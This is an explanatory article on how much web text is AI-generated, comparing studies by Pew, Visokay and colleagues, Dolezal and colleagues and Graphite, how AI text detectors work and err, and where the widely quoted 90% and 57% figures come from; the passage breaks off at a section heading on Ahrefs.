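# Estimates of How Much Web Content Is AI-Generated

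## What the percentages count and how reliable AI detectors are

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers and companies have tried to estimate how much of the text on the web comes from language models, the kind of AI system behind the chatbot. Their recent estimates vary widely. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI writing on about 10% of English-language pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 24% of pages in all languages, and *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 35% of new English-language websites. The marketing company Graphite estimates that AI generates roughly half of new articles, and a forecast of 90% still circulates.

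Much of this spread exists because the groups counted different things. Some also comes from errors by AI detectors, software that judges from the text alone whether a language model wrote it. Detectors sometimes label human writing as AI-generated and AI writing as human, and not every study corrects for these errors.

### What each figure is a share of

The biggest choice in making an estimate is whether to count all pages online at a given date, including a recipe posted in 2009, or only those first posted in a given period. People wrote nearly everything posted before late 2022, so the AI share of all pages can stay below the AI share of new pages for years. If 30% of pages date from after ChatGPT's release, and AI wrote 35% of those and none of the rest, the AI share of all pages is 10.5%. Pew Research Center's data show much the same pattern, with an AI share of 35% among the July 2026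 pages that carry a publication date after ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages have such a date in their code, and Pew warns that they are not a random subset of the web.

The estimates also differ in which pages they include. Graphite looks only at articles, which leaves out shop listings, company home pages and much else. Visokay and colleagues include any page with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, and that rule alone removes 42% of the page captures in their archive. Dolezal and colleagues keep only the longest paragraph of each page and drop the page if that paragraph has fewer than 100 words. Minimum lengths probably raise the estimates, because Visokay and colleagues estimate that long pages contain AI text about twice as often as short ones.

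Studies also differ on whether they count AI-assisted text, where a person wrote the page and a language model edited it or supplied part of it. The 24% and the 35% both include such pages, whereas Graphite's half refers to articles that are mainly AI-generated. Pew used a detector that scores each text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) and counted every text that scored 0.2 or higher. Counting this broadly can produce more false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely flagged an essay as "AI", but false alarms became much more common when "mixed" verdicts were also counted.

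Estimates also depend heavily on which languages a study includes. Pew, Graphite, and Dolezal and colleagues cover only English. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text is nearly twice as common on English-only pages as on pages without any English, so an English figure overstates the share for the web as a whole.

### What the archives leave out

Nobody has a list of every web page, so the large studies draw random samples from archives. Common Crawl, a non-profit, scans the public web roughly once a month and publishes each scan with an index of its pages. A recent scan holds about 2.7 billion captures of old and new pages, so it is well suited to estimating the AI-generated share of all pages. The Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, keeps dated copies of pages going back many years. Dolezal and colleagues took the oldest copy of each address they sampled and used its date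 as an estimate of when the page was published. This let them estimate the AI-generated share of new pages, though a page may have been online for some time before the Archive first copied it.

Common Crawl and the Wayback sample cover only publicly accessible pages. Common Crawl lacks content behind logins, inside apps or on sites that block crawlers, including many of the large social media platforms, and it probably under-represents pages behind paywalls. Minimum length requirements exclude most individual posts, comments and reviews, and if a comment thread is long enough to be included, the detector scores it as one document. It is hard to say whether these gaps raise or lower the estimates, because the missing content can include both subscription newspapers and feeds of automated replies.

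The counts also cover only text. No comparable web-wide count exists for images, audio or video, and Dolezal and colleagues say such studies are urgently needed.

### How detectors work

Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled texts. The company Pangram makes the best-known ones, including a free model, Open Pangram, which both Pew and Visokay and colleagues used for scoring. Pangram's researchers built it by further training Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model by Meta, on texts labelled as human, AI-edited or AI-generated, so that it could grade new texts on the same scale. The commercial versions split a long text into segments, score each one and combine the results. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested several detectors in mid-2026, Pangram also credits its low rate of false alarms to "hard-negative mining", which means finding human texts that the model gets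 wrong and training it on those. Because classifiers learn from examples, they can misclassify writing unlike any they were trained on.

The other kind of detector needs no labelled texts and scores how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so it can measure how improbable the words in a finished text are. This measure is called perplexity, and machine text tends to score low on it. But an unusual subject raises perplexity whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Binoculars, the predictability method that appears in several of the studies, therefore divides the text's perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one language model's predictions are according to a second, related model. If the actual words are hardly more improbable than the words a model would have predicted, the ratio is low and Binoculars flags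 the text as AI-generated.

Both methods produce a score, and someone must choose the cut-off at which a page counts as AI-generated. A looser cut-off catches more AI text but also mislabels more human writing as AI.

### From the flag rate to the AI share

The flag rate, q, is the share of pages that a detector marks as AI. Two more numbers connect it to the true share, p. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags, and the sensitivity, s, is the share of AI texts that it correctly flags. Flags come from AI pages that the detector catches and from human pages that it gets wrong:

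q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, from a 1978 paper on imperfect tests for disease. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) applied it to scientific papers. They measured f on papers from before ChatGPT and assumed that the detector missed nothing, which sets s to 1.

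Open Pangram achieved a sensitivity of 0.72 on one large benchmark. If a detector with that sensitivity flags 5% of pages and has a false-positive rate of 4.5%, the true share is 0.7%, because nearly all the flags are errors. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the true share is 5.6%. If the detector flags 50% of pages, the same two false-positive rates give true shares of 67% and 69%. Sensitivity matters more at that level. With the false-positive rate at 1%, raising the sensitivity from 0.72 to 0.90 lowers the estimate from 69% to 55%.

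False positives outnumber misses when AI text is rare, and the reverse is true when it is common. The two errors cancel at a flag rate of f / (1 − s + f), which is about 14% for the less favourable pair of numbers above and 3% for the other. The raw flag rate overestimates the share of AI text below that point and underestimates it above.

Most published figures are not corrected for both false positives and false negatives. According to Visokay et al., both Pew and Dolezal et al. report uncorrected flag rates, and Graphite adjusts only for false positives. Visokay et al. correct for both errors with a statistical model that lets the error rates vary by language and the false positive rate also vary by page type.

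### False alarms on real web pages

False positives are easier to measure than false negatives because the web contained almost no text from language models before 2022, so a detector that flags an older page is almost certainly wrong. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars, on pages from 30 Common Crawl scans from 2019 to 2021. They measured sensitivity separately on texts of known origin.

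| Test by Visokay and colleagues | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Human pages wrongly flagged, English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Human pages wrongly flagged, English plus another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| AI texts caught, English (RAID benchmark) | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| Texts by a person and a model together, caught | 94.2% | 34.1% |
| AI texts caught, other languages | 36.3% | 15.1% |

The researchers set the English cut-offs so that each detector would flag 1% of human benchmark texts. On 1.3 million real English-only pages, Open Pangram flagged more than 4%. Its false positives cluster on particular sites, and Visokay and colleagues suggest that page templates trigger them. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), which covers the company's commercial model, likewise lists bullet points, instructions and templated writing among the texts more prone to false positives,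 and advises users to remove headers and footers first.

The bilingual row is the most alarming. About a quarter of the pages in the archive mix English with another language, sometimes only in a menu or footer. If Open Pangram flags 28.5% of those pages, they alone would add about seven percentage points to the flag rate on a web with no AI text. Visokay and colleagues measured this error, so they can subtract it. Anyone who ran the same model with the same settings and reported the raw flags would get a badly wrong estimate.

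Pew used the same free model on English-language pages from before ChatGPT and got a false-positive rate of only around 1%. It had chosen its cut-off to match Pangram's commercial version, and it prepared the page text differently. Either could account for the lower rate. Because the false-positive rate depends on the whole set-up, a rate from one study cannot be used in another.

Pangram's commercial models do far better on human text. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on a random 20,100 of their pre-2022 pages, and it flagged two. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of the same pages, and Pangram 4 flagged none of those. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower false positive rate of 0.0041%, but two in 20,100, or about 0.01%, is close enough to make the company's figure believable. Price is the obstacle. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text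 detector makes only one mistake* (2026) puts it at five cents per 100 words. At 300 words a page, checking the 5.1 million pages in Visokay and colleagues' study would have cost about $770,000.

No one can be sure that a person wrote a page published after 2022, so researchers using any detector have to assume that its false-positive rate on older pages still holds or guess how it has changed. If page templates change, or people start to write more like chatbots, the detector may flag more human-written pages, and the increase can look like a rise in AI text.

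### Missed AI text

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody has a large set of ordinary web pages known to be AI-generated. Researchers use benchmarks instead, and the measured sensitivity depends on who made the texts and how. RAID, the source of the 0.72, covers many kinds of writing, but its AI-generated texts come largely from 2023 models. Visokay and colleagues also had EditLens, a more recent collection, but Open Pangram had trained on part of it and scored almost perfectly on the rest. Including EditLens would have raised the sensitivity for fully AI-generated English text from 0.725 to 0.899 and cut the estimated AI share by about a fifth, so they left it out for that detector.

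The two kinds of detector give different results on co-written text. In a small test set of 258 English essays and scientific texts, in which a language model had typically produced about three-quarters of the words, Open Pangram flagged nearly all of the texts and Binoculars flagged a third. A study using Binoculars would therefore miss much of the AI-assisted text that a study using Pangram counts. The Pangram models also flagged a quarter or more of the texts in which the AI share was below a quarter. Whether those flags are errors depends on what a study is meant to count.

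Both detectors are weak outside English. Pangram 4 caught 71% of the same non-English texts, so most of them are detectable, but Open Pangram misses many of them. Any non-English estimate based on Open Pangram depends heavily on the correction for missed pages, because with a sensitivity of 0.36, each AI-generated page it catches has to represent almost three.

Binoculars flags only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flags, which is another problem that its benchmark scores don't show. Visokay and colleagues conclude from their model that Binoculars is close to uninformative on real web pages, so although their study uses two detectors, most of the evidence comes from Open Pangram.

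### Why small tests look better

Dolezal and colleagues got much better results from detectors. They compared four before choosing one, including Binoculars and the commercial Pangram v3, on texts of 1 to 500 words, with 20 AI and 20 human samples in each length band. They also tested different languages and model families, and compared plain text with the same text inside a web page's code. Pangram v3 made no errors on texts above 50 words. Binoculars did nearly as well on plain text of that length, but it caught 11 percentage points less of the AI text when the text was inside web code.

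These results differ from those of Visokay and colleagues partly because Pangram v3 is a stronger model than the free one. The test material also explains part of the difference. Dolezal and colleagues tested clean samples, many of them fresh output from well-known chatbots, whereas a random web page may consist largely of menus and product lists. They score only the longest paragraph, which should keep much of that clutter out of their main study too. Sample size also contributes, because a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human texts will still classify all 20 texts in a sample of human writing correctly about 36% of the time.

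Larger clean tests have the same weakness to a lesser degree. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero each sorted 200 human and 200 AI texts without error. Yet their detectors disagreed on 118 of 1,000 real newspaper articles in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). Almost all the disagreements were about articles that Pangram had labeled AI; GPTZero labeled 108 of those 500 articles human. No one knows who wrote the disputed articles, but the two detectors can't both be right about them.

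Independent audits mostly confirm that the best commercial detectors are accurate in straightforward cases. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and the open-source model RoBERTa in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). According to a research brief from BFI, the university institute that issued the paper, Pangram's error rates were near zero, while open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human texts as AI. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the newer Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the fully human documents and 96.7% of the fully AI-generated ones.

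Epoch AI ran a harder test, using 495 passages that 99 well-known authors wrote before ChatGPT and new passages that three leading language models wrote in the same genres (blogging, fiction and scientific writing). Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. When the models got a plain prompt, such as a request for a story about a lost dog, each detector missed zero to two of the 297 AI passages. When the models first saw five samples of an author's work and had to imitate the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18%. They did worst on scientific writing, where each missed about a quarter or more of the imitations. Most people who fill websites with AI text probably don't go to this trouble, so the plain-prompt results may better reflect how detectors perform on the web. But the test covers only one way to avoid detection, leaving out paraphrasing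 tools and editing by hand.

In Pangram's own test on a random sample of RAID, version 3.3 missed 0.93% of the AI texts. Visokay and colleagues' figures imply that the newer Pangram 4 missed about 13% of the AI texts in their sample. The two groups used different samples, and old models may explain some of the gap. Dolezal and colleagues found that Pangram v3 failed to detect text from davinci-002 and babbage-002, two early OpenAI models that few people use now. If texts like these lower the benchmark results, then 0.72 is too low for today's web and a correction based on it overshoots.

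Detectors can be less reliable on newer models. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language models released between June 2023 and August 2026 rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained their own detectors on rewrites by each company's earlier models and tested them on rewrites by its next model, with cut-offs that allowed 1% false positives. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new models, but only 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and under 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The detectors failed where a model's vocabulary had shifted most from that of its predecessors. Pangram 3.3.2, which wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, also missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

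A rewritten abstract is closer to AI-assisted than to AI-generated text, so these numbers do not apply directly to whole web pages, but the pattern still matters for trends. Open Pangram was trained on text from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models current in the first half of 2025, and both Pew and Visokay and colleagues applied it unchanged to pages from the summer of 2026. If its flag rate levels off, AI writing may have stopped spreading, or people may have switched to models whose text it misses.

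## Figures obtained without AI detectors: the 90% forecast, the 57% translation count and telltale words

Some of the most widely repeated figures don't come from AI detectors. One is a forecast that 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2026. The 57% figure that news sites have reported since 2024 comes from a count of translated sentences. Researchers have also tried to estimate the share of AI text by counting words that chatbots use unusually often, such as "delve". All three approaches avoid the detector errors described above, but none gives a sound estimate of the AI share of the web.

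### The 90% forecast

The 90% forecast is usually credited to Europol, the European Union's police agency, whose Innovation Lab published it in a report on deepfakes, *Facing reality?*. eucrim's *Europol Report Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology* dates the report to 28 April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. The lab cited unnamed experts, who estimated that "as much as 90% of online content may be synthetically generated by 2026".

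"As much as" makes 90% an upper limit, and "may" makes the forecast less certain. The next sentence defines synthetic media as "media generated or manipulated using artificial intelligence", with no minimum amount of AI. A holiday photo retouched with an AI tool would qualify, and so would a news article that a chatbot had proofread. The lab focused mainly on faked video, audio and images and gave no separate figure for text.

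Europol did not produce the estimate either. Its footnote cites only a 2020 book, *Deepfakes* by the author and broadcaster Nina Schick, without a page number, though a reader might assume that the figure came from the more than 80 law-enforcement experts who had taken part in the lab's foresight exercises.

Schick gave a very similar forecast in *We need to talk about data*, an undated article for the accountancy body ICAEW, apparently written in 2020. Schick wrote that some experts expected 90% of all online video to be synthetic within five to seven years. This may well be the same estimate as Europol's, since the number, the unnamed experts and the rough date all match. But Schick applied it only to video and allowed that it might be "ambitious".

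Other accounts of the book give different dates. In *The hope and peril of synthetic content*, an interview with Schick, the marketing consultant Mark Schaefer (2021) recalled that an expert in the book had expected the change in three to five years. Schick answered that within five to seven years it would become increasingly evident that AI wholly or partly generates all the content people engage with. According to Riva Media's speaker profile, *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, the book predicts that AI will generate more than 90% of online content by 2030. The profile also lists Synthesia, a company that sells AI-generated video, among the firms Schick advises. None of these accounts explains how anyone arrived at 90%.

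After ChatGPT's release, Schick brought the date forward. PetaPixel's *90% of Online Content Could be Generated by AI by 2025* (2023) quotes Schick saying in a January 2023 television interview that AI "might" generate 90% of online content by 2025. RightsTech's *CES* (2023) reports a prediction from a panel at the CES technology fair that 90% of content may be AI-generated "at least in part" by then. The second prediction is much broader, since it also includes pages with only one AI-edited paragraph.

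Journalists and others who repeated Europol's sentence gradually changed it. The headline of an early news story, Maggie Harrison's *Experts*, changed "may be" to "will be", although the story itself quoted the report correctly. In 2023, EMARKETER's *Navigating the AI content boom* presented the estimate as the result of "a study by Europol". Alex Semancik's *AI content* (2024), an article for Ohio University, kept both "as much as" and "may" but credited the report without mentioning the experts. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) dropped "as much as" and said Europol itself had "estimated" that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

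Later sources have also changed the forecast's number and date. A footnote in *Dream machine* (2026) cites Europol and the research firm Gartner together as forecasting that 90–99% of content will be "AI-generated or AI-assisted" by 2030. Monica Attard, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (2026) in September, wrote that Europol predicted "a staggering 92 percent", then later on the same page called it "the 90 percent Europol figure". The page's reference list includes the original report.

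However many organisations repeat it, the 90% remains one forecast by unnamed experts. Nobody along the way counted any web pages.

### How the 57% count was made

The 57% figure comes from a very large count in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024), which examined how years of cheap machine translation had affected the web. News stories often call it an Amazon study because most of the team worked at Amazon Web Services.

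They started from ccMatrix, an existing collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs in different languages, taken from 32 Common Crawl scans. The people who built ccMatrix had used LASER, a model that converts each sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers whatever their language, so a program can find likely translations by searching for the closest matches.

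A list of pairs does not show how many languages a sentence appears in, so Thompson and colleagues merged pairs that shared a sentence. If one pair matches English "hello" with Spanish "hola" and another matches "hello" with Portuguese "olá", all three words go into one group. The team worked down from the best matches, kept each sentence once and removed near-duplicates. They ended up with 6.38 billion sentences in 2.19 billion groups, covering 90 languages.

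They call a sentence "multi-way parallel" if its group contains at least three languages. The table shows how the sentences divide by group size and the evidence that the larger groups are different.

| Languages in group | Sentences (millions) | Share of sentences | Translation quality score | Average English length (characters) | English sentences on "conversation and opinion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
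| 2 | 2,736 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 103.7 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 1,895 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86.0 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 1,004 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71.2 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 745 | 11.7% | 68.3 | 59.9 | 40.1% |

The lower three rows add up to 57.1%. This is the share of sentences appearing in three or more languages, among those for which the researchers had found at least one translation. The figure excludes sentences without a translation, which are most English sentences on the web. Only 9.4% of unique English sentences in the underlying scans had a match in another language, compared with 17.5% for French.

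Only 37.5% of the groups of translated text contain three or more languages, but they hold 57.1% of the sentences because each group contributes at least one sentence per language. The 57.1% also includes originals, since the researchers did not try to identify which sentence in a group came first. If each of the roughly 820 million groups with three or more languages has one original, translations in those groups make up about 44% of the 6.38 billion sentences.

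### Why many languages suggest machine translation

A company that hires translators pays more for each language it adds, but with free translation software an extra language costs almost nothing. Text that appears in eight or more languages is therefore probably machine-translated, though not certainly, because people have also translated some texts, such as scripture, into many languages.

Thompson and colleagues tested the idea by measuring translation quality with CometQE, a model trained on human ratings that can score a translation without a correct version to compare it with. For each of eight language directions, such as English to German, they scored a million sentence pairs at each group size. The average score was 6.2 points lower in groups of eight or more languages than in two-language groups. Scores were lower in all eight directions, and the difference remained when they compared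 sentences of similar length.

The type of text also changes with group size. Sentences in the larger groups are shorter and have lower perplexity. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and the share on conversation and opinion nearly doubled between the smallest and largest groups. The researchers then searched the web for 100 of the conversation and opinion sentences from the largest groups. Most came from articles that took little effort or expertise to write, on subjects like deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. The articles were probably written in English, since they showed no signs of translation. The researchers suspect that site owners translate them in bulk to earn advertising money, but 100 sentences on one topic are weak evidence about the web as a whole.

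The data collection method may exaggerate the amount of machine translation. LASER rates machine translations as closer to the original than human ones, so ccMatrix may include too many machine translations. Common Crawl may also collect too many translated pages, because it finds new pages by following links and multilingual sites often link to their own translations. No one labeled individual sentences as human or machine translations, so the study has no direct count of either.

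### What the 57% does and does not cover

Chatbots did not contribute to the 57% figure, because the scans behind it date from December 2017 to February 2020, more than two and a half years before ChatGPT. Free machine translation has been online since 1997, and much of what the study found probably came from systems that are crude by today's standards. Machine translation also differs from a chatbot composing a new page because it usually starts from an existing text, often written by a person.

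News coverage dropped these distinctions. A Futurism story, quoted in beSpacific's *Huge Proportion of Internet Is AI-Generated Slime, Researchers Find*, applied the 57.1% to "all of the sentences on the internet". In September 2024, Business Insider India went further, relying on a Forbes article to report that AI generates 57% of internet content. It also cited an expert's forecast of 90% by 2025, and the 57% figure made that forecast look close to coming true.

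In the ten languages with the most text in ccMatrix, a translated sentence appears in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 in the ten with the least. Most translations in languages with little online text are multi-way parallel, and a large part of their text has a translation. Thompson and colleagues conclude that a large fraction of the web text in those languages is machine-translated.

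Evidence from ParaCrawl, a separate collection of translated web text, supports this. Its team told the researchers about the simple rules it uses to remove the output of common translation plug-ins. In small languages that popular translation systems cover, those rules discard most of the sentence pairs ParaCrawl collects.

The conclusion is less certain for the smallest languages. The researchers had total sentence counts for only the 54 largest of their 90 languages, so they could not calculate what share of the text in the other 36 has a translation. They also do not expect the pattern to hold in languages that machine translation does not yet support. Where it does hold, the web text available for training a language model in a small language is largely poor translations, as it already was before chatbots.

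### Estimating the AI share from word frequencies

Language models use some words and punctuation marks more often than people do. In a mixture of human and AI text, the frequency of such a word therefore depends on how much of the text is AI-generated. The arithmetic is the same as in the correction for detector errors, with the word taking the place of the flag. If h is the word's rate in human text, a its rate in AI text and o the observed rate, the AI share p is:

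p = (o − h) / (a − h)

This method is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether AI wrote a particular page. It estimates the share of words, rather than pages, that are AI-generated, so a long AI-generated page counts for more than a short one.

An error in the assumed rate at which either people or models use a word can cut the estimated AI share by about half. Suppose people use a word 2 times per 10,000 words, models use it 12 times, and it appears 4 times on the web as a whole. The AI share is then 20%. If models actually use the word 22 times, the share is 10%. If the models' rate is 12 but people have started to use the word 3 times, the share is 11%.

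Researchers can measure how often people used telltale words on pages from before ChatGPT, but that rate may have changed since, because the mix of pages changes and people pick up phrases from the chatbots they use. The rate in AI text is harder to measure. It varies with the model, the prompt and the kind of text, and nobody knows which models produced the AI text on the web or how much people edited it. Vocabulary can also change abruptly from one model to the next, as Nakajima and Mizuno found with scientific abstracts.

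### Pew's counts of words and punctuation

Pew Research Center counted four features typical of AI text in English pages dated after ChatGPT's release and averaged the results over six months. The "AI vocabulary" column covers 27 words and phrases, including fairly distinctive ones like "tapestry" and "delve" but also everyday words such as "key" and "significant". "Negative parallelism" is the construction "it's not just X, it's Y".

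| Uses per 10,000 words, half-year from | Em dashes | Oxford commas | AI vocabulary | Negative parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 5.8 | 34.0 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| July 2023 | 4.2 | 42.6 | 21.4 | 1.9 |
| January 2024 | 5.3 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
| July 2024 | 4.6 | 44.1 | 23.6 | 2.1 |
| January 2025 | 6.3 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 2.5 |
| July 2025 | 8.6 | 51.1 | 28.2 | 2.7 |
| January 2026 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 26.0 | 2.4 |

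All four features became more common, which fits with the spread of AI writing. Pew did not convert the counts into an AI share, and the table shows why that would be risky. Almost all of the rise in AI vocabulary had happened by early 2024, whereas em dashes became less common at first and passed their starting level only in 2025. With fixed reference rates, the vocabulary counts would imply that AI text has hardly spread since early 2024, and the em dash counts would imply that it did not spread at all before 2025. The formula would give a negative AI share for the periods when em dashes were below their starting level.

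The most likely explanation is that the models changed. Newer ones may use more em dashes and fewer of the words known as signs of AI, and people who edit chatbot text may also remove those words. In either case, no single rate for how often these markers appear in AI text fits the whole period.

The starting values are also an unreliable baseline for human writing. Every page in the table dates from after ChatGPT's release, so some of the text from early 2023 may already be AI-generated. The early 2023 values are also based on few pages, because most of the 10,000 pages in each of Pew's crawl samples were undated, and only the newest of the dated ones qualified at that time.

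Even if the early 2023 rate is accepted as the human rate, the estimated AI share depends heavily on the AI rate. The count for early 2026 implies an AI share of 38% if models use 20 em dashes per 10,000 words, and 12% if they use 50.

### Spennemann's estimate from "delve into"

Dirk Spennemann's 2025 paper *"Delving into" the quantification of AI-generated content on the internet* used word counts to estimate how much web content is AI-generated. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, Spennemann tracked how often web pages contained "delve into" and "explore" before and after ChatGPT's release. Use of "delve into" had been stable and then rose very steeply. Spennemann concluded that at least 30% of active web pages contain AI-generated text, and probably closer to 40%.

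The sudden rise after years of stability is good evidence that AI text was spreading, since it is hard to think of another reason why so many people would start using the phrase at once. It is much weaker evidence that the AI share was 30% or 40%. Calculating a share from the rise requires knowing how often the AI pages then online used the phrase, and a sample of ChatGPT's output cannot show that for text from other models or text that people had edited. "Explore" is an even weaker marker, because people have long used it on travel sites and in website menus.

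Spennemann's figure also looks too high for early 2025 when compared with later measurements. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of pages had AI text in August 2026, more than a year later and after further growth. Their estimate covers all languages, while "delve into" can reveal AI text only in English, where such text is more common, but this seems to explain only part of the gap.

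## Company studies of new articles and search results

Marketing and software companies have produced several of the most quoted figures based on AI detectors. Graphite estimated that half of new articles are AI-generated, and Ahrefs, which sells tools for search marketing, found that 74% of new pages contain some AI text. Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector, has published estimates for Google results and for individual platforms such as LinkedIn.

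### Graphite's two studies

The first study, Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, came out in October 2025. Graphite took random pages from Common Crawl and kept English-language articles and listicles with at least 100 words and a publication date between January 2020 and May 2025. Axios reported a sample of 65,000 pages at the time, but Graphite's page now lists 43,000, with no explanation for the change. The commercial detector Surfer scored each article in 500-word chunks, and Graphite counted an article as AI-generated if Surfer flagged more than half of its text.

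By this count, AI-generated articles first outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024, although their share had been fairly stable since that May. Notebookcheck reported the result as 52% and wrongly applied it to all written content on the internet.

In May 2026, Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* replaced the first study. It uses newer data and averages the results of three detectors, which lowers the estimated AI share by 3.3 percentage points on average.

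| | Graphite, October 2025 | Graphite, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 65,000, later given as 43,000 | 55,400 |
| Latest publication date | May 2025 | March 2026 |
| Detectors | Surfer | Pangram, Copyleaks, GPTZero |
| Human articles wrongly flagged | 4.2% | 1.4% to 1.8% |
| AI articles missed | 0.6% | 0.1% to 2.0% |
| AI share one year after ChatGPT | 39% | 35.9% |
| AI share two years after ChatGPT | just over half | 48% |
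| AI share at the end of the data | about half | 49.9% |

The three detectors give different kinds of output, so Graphite converted each result to a yes or no. Copyleaks estimates how much of an article is AI-generated, and Graphite counted the article if that share was larger than the human-written share. Pangram has a third category for AI-assisted text, which Graphite treated as AI-generated. GPTZero gives one verdict for the whole article, and Graphite counted both "AI" and "mixed" verdicts, although a mixed article may not be mostly AI-generated. GPTZero labeled 6.4% of the articles mixed, so leaving them out would lower the three-detector average by two or three percentage points.

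Graphite charts the detectors separately and describes their trends as similar, but it does not report how often they disagree about the same article.

### Graphite's error tests

Graphite measured false positives on about 15,700 articles from its sample that were dated before ChatGPT's release. This is a good test because the estimate covers the same kind of pages. To measure misses, Graphite had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each write 2,000 articles from short summaries of older ones. Copyleaks did worst, missing 4.9% of Gemini's articles. No detector missed more than 0.6% of the articles by GPT-5 or Claude.

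Visokay and colleagues say Graphite adjusts for false positives, but Graphite's own account of its method mentions only a plain average. The error rates Graphite reports are so low that applying the standard correction with their averages only lowers the latest share from 49.9% to 49.6%. The correction matters more for the first study, because Surfer had more false positives. It changes the shares one year after ChatGPT's release to 36.6% in the first study and 35.2% in the second, which removes about half the gap between them.

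The miss rates are the weaker part of the test because they come from unedited articles by three models, whereas articles on the web come from many models and people may have rewritten them. Graphite acknowledges that it did not test human-edited drafts and that accuracy may be lower for other models. If the detectors miss 15% of the AI-generated articles on the web, the true share is about 58%.

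Edited drafts are also hard to classify as human or AI writing. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and Amazon Web Services, told Axios that human and AI writing is now "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy". Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of Graphite's articles. Such articles may be rare, or the detector may be classifying most of them as human-written or AI-generated.

### Which articles the sample includes

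Graphite's sample included only pages with article schema markup, code that labels a page as an article for search engines. Site owners add it largely to improve how their pages appear in search results, so the sample probably contains too much marketing content and too few personal pages. If marketers use AI more than other writers, as seems likely, Graphite's estimate of one half is too high for articles in general. Like other English-only estimates, it also overstates the share across all languages.

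Missing newspapers could also make the estimate of AI-generated content too high. Axios pointed out that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl and presumably publish mostly human writing. Graphite reasonably defends Common Crawl as the best free, public stand-in for the web, but the archive still lacks those sites.

The publication dates come from the sites themselves. If an owner puts a new date on an old human-written article, it counts as recent and lowers the measured AI share. An old article rewritten with AI under its original date looks like a false positive. Graphite's notes refer to a March 2026 crawl. If the whole sample came from that crawl, it is missing AI-generated articles from 2023 on sites that have since closed, and the estimated AI share for the early part of the rise is too low.

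### Whether the plateau is real

Graphite reports that AI-generated articles made up 49.6% of new articles in the first quarter of 2025, 50.9% in the fourth quarter and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. The sample has roughly 3,000 articles per quarter after ChatGPT's release, so each figure has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. That is too imprecise to identify the quarter in which AI-generated articles first outnumbered human-written ones. The share could have slowly risen or fallen by a few points, but the data rule out anything like the growth of 2023.

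Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* took the plateau as a sign that machine-generated writing may have a limit, at least for now. Graphite hypothesizes that publishers stopped adding more AI-generated articles because they found that these do poorly in search, but it has no data on publishers' decisions.

AI text may instead have become harder to detect. If the true share rose from 50% to 60% between early 2025 and early 2026, the detectors' miss rate would have had to rise from about 1% to 18% for the measured share to stay at 50%. That is as high as the worst result in Epoch AI's test, where models imitated a particular author's style. Nearly all publishers of AI articles would have had to make a similar effort, or many would have had to use something more effective, such as paraphrasing software. A hidden rise of ten points in a year therefore seems unlikely, but a smaller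 one is quite possible.

Graphite's best answer to this objection is its tests on the three models, which were all current in early 2026 and whose plain output the detectors caught nearly every time. But its data end in March 2026, and later models may be harder to catch, as Nakajima and Mizuno found with Muse-Glimmer. The AI-generated share of new articles could also level off while the share of all pages rises, as Pew Research Center measured, because new articles keep adding to an archive that people mostly wrote.

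### Why Ahrefs' 74% can be right too

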